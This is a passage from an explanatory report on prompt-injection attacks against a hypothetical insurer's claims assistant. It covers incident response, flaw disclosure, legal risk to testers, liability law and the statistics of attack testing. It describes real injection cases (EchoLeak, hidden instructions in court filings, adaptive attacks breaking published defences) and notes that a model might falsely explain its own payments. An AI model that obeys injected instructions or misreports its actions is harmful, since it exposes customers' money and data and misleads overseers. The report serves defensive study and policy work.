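The insurer also needs a way to pay claims without the model, which it could lose even without being attacked. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, recount that the US government shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its launch, over an alleged jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards). Any firm that had already built on that model would have lost it through no fault of its own. If the assistant normally handles 60 claims a day and a trained employee can handle 20, the insurer needs three trained employees, and it should occasionally work for a day without the assistant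 to check that they can handle the claims. A spare model from another supplier would help in an outage but is a poor fallback during an attack, because the same malicious email may work on both.

### During an attack

Meta took more than six weeks to identify its flaw, and did so at about the time that reports of hijacked accounts were spreading on social media. The insurer can watch for signs that are easier to spot than a change in the model's behaviour, such as a daily cap reached by noon or a cluster of payments to new bank accounts. It can also plant a file for a fictitious customer. Handling a genuine claim would never require opening that file, so any attempt to do so should set off an alarm. The insurer can do all this without the developer's help, though the developer is better placed to see the same attack hitting several of its customers at once.

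To contain an attack without switching everything off, the insurer can first remove the assistant's access to payments and files and let it draft replies for staff to check. It should also cancel payments that the assistant has approved but the bank has not yet sent. Meta did the equivalent when it invalidated the password-reset links that attackers might still have held.

The insurer can decide more easily whether to suspend the whole service if it has written a rule in advance. The claims assistant is probably not high-risk, so Article 26 of the AI Act would not supply one. A sensible rule would be stricter about disclosed files than about forged payments, because the insurer can absorb a forged payment of 500 euros and perhaps recover it, but cannot take back a medical record that has reached a stranger. The insurer might suspend the assistant after one unexplained disclosure of another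 customer's file, but only stop further payments after one doubtful payment. Somebody with the authority to apply the rule must be on duty at all hours.

Suspending a model can also harm the people who rely on it. Meta had introduced its assistant partly because users who lost their accounts had long struggled to reach a person, so disabling it presumably left some of them without help. The same would happen to the insurer's customers with a hole in the roof if it had not prepared a fallback.

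Staff should copy the evidence before they change anything. The copy should include the emails, the files the assistant opened, the time and amount of each action, the insurer's standing instructions to the model, and the model's version. Staff also need to keep the suspicious emails away from the assistant, because asking it to summarise one would expose it to the attack again.

### After an attack

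The insurer now has to reconstruct what the model read and did. It needs logs for this, because the model, if asked, could give a plausible but false explanation of a payment. Some firms already trace agents on a large scale. SiliconANGLE reports that Uber's system, ADR, reconstructs the full causal chain of an agent's actions and covers more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. The insurer would need far less, but its logs must at least connect each payment to the email that prompted it.

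Poor records make the later steps harder. Meta had no evidence of what information, if any, the attackers had viewed, so it had to list everything the accounts might have exposed, from birth dates to private messages. If an insurer can't prove that the assistant opened only three policyholders' files, it may have to write to every policyholder instead of just those three.

Restoring a known good state means returning the system to a version from before the attack. The insurer can do this for its own software, its instructions to the model and the documents the model looks up. It does not control the model, and the developer may already have withdrawn the earlier version. The insurer should also search the customer files for injected text, since the assistant will otherwise read that text again the next time it opens the file. ETSI requires operators to have tested recovery plans but only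 recommends that they be able to restore a known good state.

The insurer should send the developer the malicious email and the model version, so that the developer can look for the same attack elsewhere. If personal data has leaked, the General Data Protection Regulation requires the insurer to notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of discovering the leak, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the insurer must also tell the people affected without undue delay, including the policyholder who never wrote to the assistant. Other insurers would benefit from hearing about the attack too, but there is no established way to tell them. *Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents* (Mboizi, 2026) describes a draft scheme from Nvidia and an industry alliance for pooling reports and evidence after breaches involving agents.

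Before bringing the assistant back, the insurer should repeat the original attack, try variations on it, and check that honest claims still go through. It should also look for the same mistake in its other systems. Meta promised to restore the missing check before relaunching its tool and to review similar account-recovery processes across its platforms.

### Depending on somebody else's model

The insurer cannot retrain a bought-in model, so it can only work around a new kind of injected instruction until the developer hardens the model, which may not happen quickly. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several leading developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper write that even with these contacts, the developers dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable for fixing it and don't guarantee that they will act.

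The developer can also change the model after the insurer has tested it. If a different model is reading the emails by June, a test from March is weak evidence about the assistant. ETSI recommends, but does not require, that developers help operators with such changes, for example through previews and versioned APIs (interfaces through which one program uses another). A versioned API lets the insurer keep requesting the model it tested. But an insurer that stays on an old version misses any hardening in the new one, and developers eventually retire old models.

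The insurer can partly protect itself by running the same 200 test emails through the assistant every night. If the assistant normally obeys the instructions in two of them and one morning the count is 15, something has changed, even if nobody announced it. The insurer would then have reason to switch off payments until staff know more. A steady count offers only limited reassurance, because the developer's update may have opened a weakness that none of the 200 emails tests.

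A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on a company's own emails and documents, shows the weakness and the advantage of depending on a supplier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that researchers at Aim Labs found an attacker could extract confidential data by sending a single email, without the recipient doing anything. They told Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished its fix in May, and the researchers published their findings on 11 June under the name EchoLeak. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that, according to Microsoft, nobody had exploited the flaw outside research and customers did not need to act.

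Customers could have done little about EchoLeak specifically. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the flaw's entry in a public database, classes Copilot as an exclusively hosted service, so customers had no patch to install. The entry appeared only after the fix, so customers had used a vulnerable assistant for about four months while Microsoft knew of the problem. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* attributes the exposure to the default settings, so a customer with stricter settings might have been safer. A company that had kept its most sensitive documents out of Copilot's reach would also have had less to lose. Both precautions cut permissions, and customers could have taken them without knowing about the flaw.

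The advantage is that Microsoft could protect every customer at once. It did so again in August 2026, when it fixed another set of Copilot flaws on its own servers, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. When a vendor can change a model without asking customers, their old tests become unreliable, but they don't have to install the repair themselves.

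### How people report flaws

There appear to be few recent figures on how many deployers take the steps above. Uber's tracing system shows what a large technology company can do, but it is weak evidence about an average insurer. There are better figures on the channels outsiders use to report flaws. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 prominent reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Nine of the 12 systems allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations, but only three accepted anonymous reports. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. The experts came mainly from universities, AI developers and organisations that collect reports, so the study provides little evidence of what happens when someone emails an insurer about its chatbot.

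Ordinary software has a well-tested procedure for disclosing flaws. A researcher tells the maker privately, gives it a few months to fix the flaw, and then publishes. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has helped arrange such disclosures since 1988. The disclosure of EchoLeak followed this procedure closely, probably because Microsoft could fix the product around the model.

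The procedure works less well when the weakness is in the model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explained in an early analysis that machine-learning flaws are often harder to pinpoint than ordinary software flaws. If a developer can only make an attack succeed less often, it is unclear when the flaw counts as repaired and the researcher may publish. Reports also need more detail than usual. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version and which product the reporter used to access it, but most forms ask only for the model's name or leave these details to free text.

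Reporting a flaw that several companies share is also slow. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that a researcher who wanted to warn a dozen organisations could spend a day or more filling in forms, some of them the wrong ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. When Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI evidence of a serious jailbreak in October 2025, the company sent only an automated reply. These exclusions matter less for an attack that steals a policyholder's file, because the same programmes tend to accept reports of data theft.

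Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool for jailbreaks because repairing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. This is a good reason to accept reports, even if Google is right that no single repair will end the problem. They also object that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reward programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks forbid researchers from discussing even a repaired flaw without permission. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks is more open, though it pays nothing. Anyone can submit a report without a confidentiality agreement and warn other affected companies.

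Longpre and colleagues built a tool, FLARE-AI, to replace the dozen forms with one. A reporter answers as few as six required questions and chooses which organisations should receive the report. The CERT Coordination Center can then review the report and alert all the affected suppliers, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. When it was released in July 2026, the tool was still a demonstration and delivered reports to only a few organisations.

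The insurer needs its own reporting channel, and ETSI requires operators to publish a disclosure policy. The insurer can fix some reported problems itself, such as a missing check on bank accounts. It will have to pass other reports to the developer, and it should tell the reporter when it does, or the report may get lost between the two firms.

### Legal protection for testers

A researcher who tests someone else's assistant without permission may be breaking the law, even with good intentions. The main legal risk in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, which allows prosecutions and private lawsuits. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) judged that evasion was unlikely to violate the Act, because the tester only sends queries that the system accepts. They considered copying a model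 through its answers riskier, since some courts treated a breach of a service's terms as unlawful access, but they expected the Supreme Court to reject that broad reading. The Court largely did so in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), but left open whether contracts and policies can set the limits of lawful access.

The US Justice Department has also told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. It is less clear how far this covers AI testing, and CyberScoop reports that HackerOne, a company that runs flaw-reporting programmes, had pressed the department for guidance. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard "safe harbor" for AI research. A company that adopts it authorises good-faith testing and promises not to take legal action over that testing.

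Such a promise gives testers only limited protection. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) points out that companies can shield researchers from civil claims but not from criminal liability. A company also cannot make promises for others, as the software platform GitHub warns in its own policy. If the insurer invites people to attack its assistant, the language model's developer could still ban or sue them for breaking its terms. The insurer should therefore get the developer's agreement first and state in its policy exactly which systems the invitation covers.

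British testers have less protection. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no defence for good-faith research, and in May 2026 the government announced plans to amend it. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* quotes people briefed on the proposal, who said the new defence would cover only scanning internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability, without confirming that it was real. Only British nationals with a particular accreditation would qualify. About 300 people hold it, in a sector that employs nearly 70,000. The Home Office said it was still refining the plans.

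A legal defence limited to scanning would not protect someone who emails a claims assistant to see whether it obeys hidden instructions, because sending the email goes beyond scanning. The insurer can give testers more protection than the proposed law would by permitting them in writing to attack a copy of the assistant that holds only fictitious customers' records. The Act punishes unauthorised access, so this permission would remove most of the legal risk to testers, and no real policyholder's file would be at stake.

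## Who pays when an attack succeeds?

When an attack succeeds, someone loses money, privacy or health, and the attacker has usually disappeared. In 2018 Siva Kumar and colleagues asked whether the maker of the drone in their example would have to pay for the harm. They found that courts had no industry standard for telling careless machine-learning practice from responsible practice. Even the best image recognition at the time made errors that attackers could exploit, so it was unclear whether selling such a drone was careless.

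A court can now compare a firm's conduct with more published standards and guidance. ETSI's standard requires developers to test what they release, and the FDA's draft guidance names evasion and poisoning as threats to medical devices. A developer that never considered an attack on its model would struggle to call that reasonable in 2026. But neither document specifies how much resistance is enough, and following common practice is not a complete defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, American tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to pick up the forecast. The court held the owners liable even though most tug companies did not supply radios, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

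### Negligence, and the criminal in between

A person who sues for negligence in England must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of the required standard, caused the loss by doing so, and could have foreseen it. *AI liability*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, takes this test from a July 2026 statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice. The statement is not law, though *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted the group's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. American law has much the same requirements for negligence.

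The duty is easier to establish against some defendants than others. A hospital owes one to its patients, and cannot avoid liability by blaming a supplier. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law part 2* gives the taskforce's example of an NHS trust that buys a defective diagnostic tool, which must compensate the injured patient and can then seek a contribution from the developer. A developer has no contract with the patient, but Mondaq's *AI Liability* reports that it could still face liability if it created a "source of danger". Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* adds that the developer's exposure grows with how much the system does without human input. The taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain. This gives them little protection against claims over prompt injection,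 because the industry can foresee it.

A negligence claim is harder to bring over leaked data than over an injury. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), the English High Court rejected a negligence claim from a customer whose details hackers had stolen from a retailer. The retailer already had a duty under data-protection law, and negligence does not compensate distress alone.

The attacker's crime does not automatically break the chain of causation. English law seldom makes anyone responsible for a stranger's wrongdoing, but *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970) is an exception. Young offenders escaped from officers who were supposed to be guarding them and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable, because this was just what careless guarding was likely to lead to. Under a similar rule in the American *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of the law,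 a crime does not excuse conduct that was careless because it risked that crime. An insurer that lets its claims assistant follow any instruction in an email is careless because somebody might send a malicious one.

### The Hand formula

Judge Learned Hand expressed the standard of care as a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its cost, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L. This assumes that the precaution would have prevented the accident. If it stops only a share s of attacks, the right comparison is between B and s × P × L.

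Suppose a large insurer can buy a filter for incoming emails for 40,000 euros a year. Without it, the insurer has a 2% chance each year of a breach costing 5 million euros, an expected loss of 100,000 euros a year. Narrower permissions would cost 2,000 euros a year and halve the damage from a breach.

| Precaution | Cost per year (euros) | Expected loss prevented (euros) | Negligent to leave it out? |
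|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, if it stops 90% of attacks | 40,000 | 90,000 | Yes |
| Filter, if it stops 30% of attackers who adapt to it | 40,000 | 30,000 | No |
| Narrower permissions | 2,000 | 50,000 | Yes |

The filter is worth its price only if it stops more than 40% of attacks, so whether the insurer has a legal duty to buy it depends on how it was tested. A test with a fixed list of known attacks might give the 90% figure, while a test by people who have studied the filter might give 30%. After a breach, each side will argue for the test that suits it. An insurer that didn't buy the filter will say that it hardly works, while one that did will cite the 90% as proof of its care.

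A court ought to ask which test better resembles the attackers the insurer could expect. If four in five reuse known tricks and the fifth adapts, the filter stops 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of attacks, and leaving the filter out is negligent again. That calculation weights every attacker equally, though those who adapt may well cause most of the damage.

The test result also matters when the victim has to prove causation, because civil courts usually ask whether the filter would more likely than not have stopped the attack. A filter that stops 90% of such attacks would probably have stopped this one. If it stops only 30%, it probably would not have, so the victim could lose even after convincing the court that the insurer should have bought the filter.

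Narrower permissions are a duty under any of the tests, because they limit the damage from a successful attack. They also make the filter less valuable. Once the insurer narrows permissions, the expected loss falls to 50,000 euros, so the filter must stop more than 80% of attacks to justify its cost of 40,000 euros. It stops only 78%, so it is no longer a duty.

Few courts do this calculation explicitly. English judges weigh the likelihood and seriousness of harm against the cost of avoiding it, but don't multiply them, and American juries mostly hear about "reasonable care". Nobody has a reliable yearly probability for an attack anyway, because attackers change their methods. But L in the formula includes the policyholder's loss as well as the insurer's, so an insurer cannot use its own tolerance for risk to justify omitting a precaution, as ETSI's wording on cost might allow.

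### The Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products whether or not they were at fault, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. It covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", as many summaries still do. The EU corrected this in May 2026 because it left products launched on 9 December under neither the new rules nor the old ones.

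Software now counts as a product under the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Its recitals include software that customers reach over the internet, and treat the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. A firm that develops a product for its own use is also a manufacturer, which seems to include the insurer with its claims assistant. The company that made the language model could be liable alongside the insurer, as the maker of a component. It would avoid liability if it proved that the defect came from the insurer's design, for example because the insurer connected the model to a payment function without limits.

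A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements", and a vulnerability can itself be a defect. A defective product remains defective even if the manufacturer warns users about the problem. ETSI lets developers handle prompt injection partly by warning operators and users, so a manufacturer can satisfy ETSI's provision on warnings and still have sold a defective product.

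If a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the damage in question, the court presumes the product is defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. A breach of Article 15(5) of the AI Act could trigger this presumption once that article applies, but a breach of a voluntary standard such as ETSI's cannot.

Manufacturers also remain responsible after the sale for as long as they can update the product. Suppose researchers publish a new attack on an X-ray classifier, the maker does nothing for a year, and the attack then leads to a patient's injury. The maker cannot defend itself by arguing that the product was safe when it was sold if the defect is the lack of an update needed for safety. The Directive does not itself require anyone to supply updates. Prighter's *Recital 31* shows that the Cyber Resilience Act sets that duty and leaves liability to the Directive. If the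 maker supplies an update and a hospital fails to install it, the maker is not liable for its absence.

Under the Directive, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available at the time. Member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. The defence should rarely succeed in claims involving prompt injection or evasion, because these weaknesses are thoroughly documented. A manufacturer might argue that a particular new attack was undiscoverable, and courts will have to decide how narrowly to define the defect.

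Under the Directive, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The recitals give the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. The injured person's own carelessness, such as ignoring a security update, can reduce it.

Victims also get help proving their case. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose necessary and proportionate evidence, including documents compiled for the purpose. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes a defect. A claimant who faces excessive technical difficulty need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works. A court could therefore order a developer to disclose its attack tests, with some protection for trade secrets.

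### What the Directive leaves out

Under the Directive, only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used even partly for work. Under the recitals, pure economic loss and breaches of privacy do not by themselves trigger liability. Software sold purely between businesses falls largely outside the regime, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

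| What the attack does | Does the Directive cover the loss? | Where the victim can turn instead |
|---|---|---|
| A sticker on a stop sign fools a car, which hits a pedestrian | Yes, if the car was defective | Traffic and negligence law |
| An injected instruction makes a home assistant delete family photographs | Yes, unless the owner can restore them for free | Contract |
| A policyholder's medical file reaches a stranger | No, unless it causes a recognised psychological illness | Data-protection law |
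| The claims assistant pays forty forged claims | No | The insurer's contracts and its own insurance |

Theft of data and theft of money are the most likely attacks on a language-model agent, and they are mostly in the lower half of the table. The Directive does much more for people injured when deceptive inputs make a car or medical device fail.

It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a product is liable for defects in the software. An open-weight model from a university is probably exempt, while a company that gives its model away to attract paying customers may not be.

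A victim generally cannot use the Directive against a private company until it becomes national law, and governments have been slow to pass the legislation. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that only Hungary had done so by June 2026. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found no published draft in Ireland on 4 December, five days before the deadline. Compensation could therefore depend for a while on which country the attack happened in.

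A second EU law would have helped people whom the Directive leaves out. The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order AI providers to hand over evidence and, under certain conditions, presume causation (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*). In February 2025 the Commission announced that it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025), and the formal withdrawal notice followed on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025). Most other AI claims now depend on national law (Micallef Grimaud, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, 2026).

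### How contracts move the loss

The UK taskforce expects firms in the supply chain to settle most losses by contract. A seller can use a disclaimer to say that it does not promise something, such as resistance to prompt injection, and a limitation clause to cap what it will pay, often at a year's fees. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses. Terms of use can forbid the uses that worry the seller most.

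A liability cap can shift nearly all of the loss to the customer. If the insurer pays the language-model company 60,000 euros a year and the contract caps liability at that sum, a breach costing 5 million leaves the insurer to bear 4.94 million, even if the model alone was to blame. The company then has little financial reason to harden the model, although it may be the party that could prevent the breach most cheaply. A large insurer could bargain for a higher cap, or for a warranty that the model will resist a stated share of attacks. The value of such a warranty depends on how the model is tested, so the contract should say who attacks the model, what they know about its defences and how many attempts they get.

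A contract binds only the parties to it, so the cap doesn't affect the claims of the policyholder, who never agreed to it. The Directive also forbids manufacturers to limit their liability to an injured person by contract. It does let a small software firm agree with a larger manufacturer that the manufacturer won't pass the cost of a defective component back to it, but the manufacturer still has to pay the victim.

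Terms of use may offer weak protection even when the victim accepted them. In *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers*, Hill (2026) reports a senior New York enforcement attorney's warning that an agent's terms might not fully shield its makers if the agent mishandles users' money. The attorney mentioned product liability as one possible basis for a lawsuit.

### How insurers treat AI losses

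Our invented insurer would want its own insurance against an attack, but its policies might not cover one. General liability policies often didn't mention AI, so neither the insurer nor the policyholder could be sure what was covered. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses, drafted by the data company Verisk, that exclude claims arising from generative AI. Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re, for example, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, though such cover does not necessarily include sabotage.

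Cyber and crime policies seem better suited to attacks, but coverage depends heavily on their wording. A policy that covers "unauthorised access" may not cover an attack by injected email, because the sender used an address open to everyone. American courts faced a similar question when fraudsters tricked employees into sending money. In 2016 one federal appeals court held that a computer-fraud policy did not cover a loss by the oil company Apache, and in 2018 another held that a similar policy covered a loss by Medidata, a software firm. The claims assistant is in much the same position as those employees, so a buyer should ask for the policy to cover injected instructions explicitly.

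Insurers could reward good defences with lower premiums. If a filter cut the expected loss from 100,000 to 10,000 euros a year, an underwriter could charge far less. But if the expected loss against adaptive attackers were actually 70,000 euros, that premium would be too low to cover it. Court decisions also affect the price. Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, written for casualty insurers, calls American courts' treatment of AI liability critical to judging the risk. So far, the courts have given insurers little guidance.

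### What courts have decided

No court appears to have decided who must compensate the victim of an attack on a machine-learning model. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* noted in July 2026 that few AI liability cases of any kind had reached the courts. In the decisions that involve prompt injection, courts punished the people who tried it.

On 6 August 2026, a Connecticut judge sanctioned Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a lawsuit against the New York Bariatric Group, for hiding instructions to AI models in white text in his filings. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, describe this as apparently the first American decision of its kind. The court did not use AI to read filings, so the instructions had no effect, but the judge held that the attempt itself was wrong and made Elliott file on paper, in person. Mondaq's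 *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One* also covers a Brazilian case from May, in which a labour court's AI system flagged a hidden instruction before the model processed it. The court fined the two lawyers responsible 10% of the sum in dispute, about $16,000. Nobody suffered a loss in either case, so neither court had to decide who should bear one.

Two other rulings concern AI systems that went wrong without an attacker. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers. A deployer that blames customers for trusting its manipulated assistant might also fail. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot's makers go ahead, without deciding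 whether the claims were justified. It rejected the argument that a chatbot is only a service.

The most useful precedent for the policyholder is a December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency that had exposed the data of millions of people. The court held that a successful hack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the agency had to prove its measures were appropriate. The agency could not avoid liability merely because criminals had done the damage, and a person's fear that someone will misuse their data can itself deserve compensation. Although the case did not involve AI, an insurer whose assistant leaked a file would face the same burden of proof and would need good test records to meet it.

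### Strict liability or negligence?

Under negligence, a careful firm pays nothing when an attack succeeds, so the victim bears the remaining risk. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether that is adequate for AI agents if reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger to third parties. The Hand formula requires only precautions that cost less than the expected loss they prevent. The insurer with narrow permissions and no filter may therefore have done all that the law requires, even though an expected loss of 50,000 euros a year remains.

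The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that this also affects whether firms take up a risky activity. Suppose the assistant saves the insurer 45,000 euros a year in staff time, and policyholders bear all of the remaining 50,000. Society loses 5,000 euros a year, but the insurer gains 45,000 and will keep using the assistant. Under strict liability the insurer would pay the 50,000, so it would go back to handling claims by hand. It would not buy more filters, because they would still cost more than they saved.

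Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026) gives the traditional reasons for strict liability: manufacturers can spread a loss through insurance or prices, and injured people struggle to prove fault. Both apply with some force to a patient who would otherwise have to show how a poisoned data set changed her dose.

The case against strict liability is that firms pay for all the harm without collecting all the benefit. Faster insurance payments help customers with damaged roofs, and an early diagnosis helps a patient far more than it earns the software's maker. A firm liable for every loss might withdraw a system that does more good than harm, and small developers might be the first to leave the market.

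In practice the choice is less stark, because the Directive requires a defect, and people may not be entitled to expect a model that resists every attack. To decide what they can expect, a court will probably ask which safer designs were available and what they cost, which is close to Hand's question. The burden of proof may then matter more than what the liability is called. In Great Britain, the Law Commission's *Product liability* proposes extending strict liability to AI systems, with a consultation open until 14 January 2027. Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* reports that where a defect is exceptionally hard to prove, defendants would have to either accept it, with damages starting at 50%, or disprove it. In the United States, around the end of September 2026, several senators called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users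 of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

Strict liability suits people who never chose the risk, such as the pedestrian and the policyholder. Between an insurer and its model supplier, negligence and contract are enough, because both can read the terms, test the system and buy insurance. The Directive roughly follows this division, but it wrongly excludes the leak of the policyholder's file from strict liability, so she has to rely on data-protection law.

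One objection to both kinds of liability is that they could discourage firms from looking for flaws or admitting to them. A test report showing that attackers succeed 30% of the time is as useful to a claimant's lawyer as to an engineer, so a cautious legal department might prefer that nobody ran the test. There is better evidence that legal risk deters outside researchers, whom Siva Kumar and colleagues described as fearing hacking law, but it probably deters companies too.

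Liability can be arranged so that a firm doesn't benefit from staying ignorant of flaws. Under negligence, failing to run an obvious test can count against a firm, as can knowing about a flaw. Under the Directive, the defence of undiscoverable defects depends on the best knowledge available anywhere, so a firm gains nothing by avoiding the test. The Directive also doesn't treat the release of an update as proof by itself that the earlier version was defective, and American evidence rules similarly stop claimants from using a later repair to prove fault or a defect. These rules address the worry that liability discourages testing and repair better than the worry that it discourages publication, because a firm that announces a flaw may still be telling victims for the first time that they have someone to sue.

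## What can attack testing prove about a model?

An attack success rate depends on who is attacking, what they know and how often they may try, as well as on the system. An email filter can therefore stop 90% of attacks in one test and 30% in another, and both results can be correct if the attackers differed. A single successful attack proves that a system is vulnerable, but failed attacks are weaker evidence that it isn't, and how strong that evidence is depends on the number and quality of the attacks.

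### Fixed lists and adaptive attackers

The simplest test runs a list of known attacks against a system and counts how many succeed. It takes little effort to run and can be repeated, so it is useful for noticing change, as with the 200 emails the insurer sends its claims assistant every night. A failure is also conclusive evidence of a weakness, since any attacker can copy a published attack.

Passing is less informative. The attacks on the list are usually older than the defence, so nobody designed them to get around it. A developer can also train a model on the list, which may teach it the wording of those attacks without making it harder to fool in general. The result is also an average, whereas an attacker needs only one attack that works. If a filter blocks 990 of 1,000 listed emails, the attack success rate is 1%, but an attacker who finds one of the remaining ten can send it to every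 insurer that uses the filter.

In an adaptive test, the attackers know the defence, design their attacks against it and change their approach when they fail. Researchers on image classifiers took about a decade to accept that they needed such tests. In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) recounts how teams repeatedly published defences with good results, only for other teams to break them with better-aimed attacks. In 2018 a single study broke seven defences from one leading conference. Two years later, Croce and Hein ran a stronger set of attacks on more than 50 defended models. Accuracy under attack was lower than first reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. Some defences had hidden the signal that attack programs follow to find weak points, but had not removed the weak points themselves.

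Croce and Hein's attacks became the basis of a public leaderboard, but because its list of attacks was fixed, newer attacks could reverse its rankings. In 2023 Dai and colleagues tested 16 models with nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When they counted only the attack that worked best against each model, the models did worse than random guessing.

The pattern recurred with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers reported near-zero attack success for most of them. The team included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who had no obvious reason to make language models look weak. They gave the attackers ample computing power because they were testing whether a defence works at all, not how much computing power it takes to break.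 Their result is strong evidence against the original near-zero figures, but it does not show how often an ordinary fraudster would succeed.

### What a clean result rules out

If testers make 520 attempts and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be above zero. Let p be the chance that each attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 520 fail is (1 − p)^520. Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/520), or about 0.57%. This is called the 95% upper bound, because a system with a higher rate would produce no successes in 520 attempts less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses 520 because AdvBench, a popular list of harmful requests, has that many entries.

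An attack success rate of 0.57%, about one in 174, applies to each attempt, and attackers can usually try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. At 0.57%, it is 44%. To be 95% confident that an attacker with 100 attempts has no more than a 5% chance of succeeding, testers would need about 5,840 trials with no successful attack.

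These calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, which isn't true if the attacker learns from failures. Suppose the first attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and the chance rises by 0.1 percentage points after each failure. After 100 attempts, the attacker is 99.5% likely to have succeeded, compared with 9.5% for one who never improves. Testers who never learn could run 200 trials without a successful attack and still have no evidence of how much learning would help an attacker.

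Repeated attacks can also succeed less often than they would if attempts were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on this Anthropic model from November 2025 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 38% after ten and 99% after 100. Attacks probably succeeded quickly in some scenarios and failed nearly every time in others.

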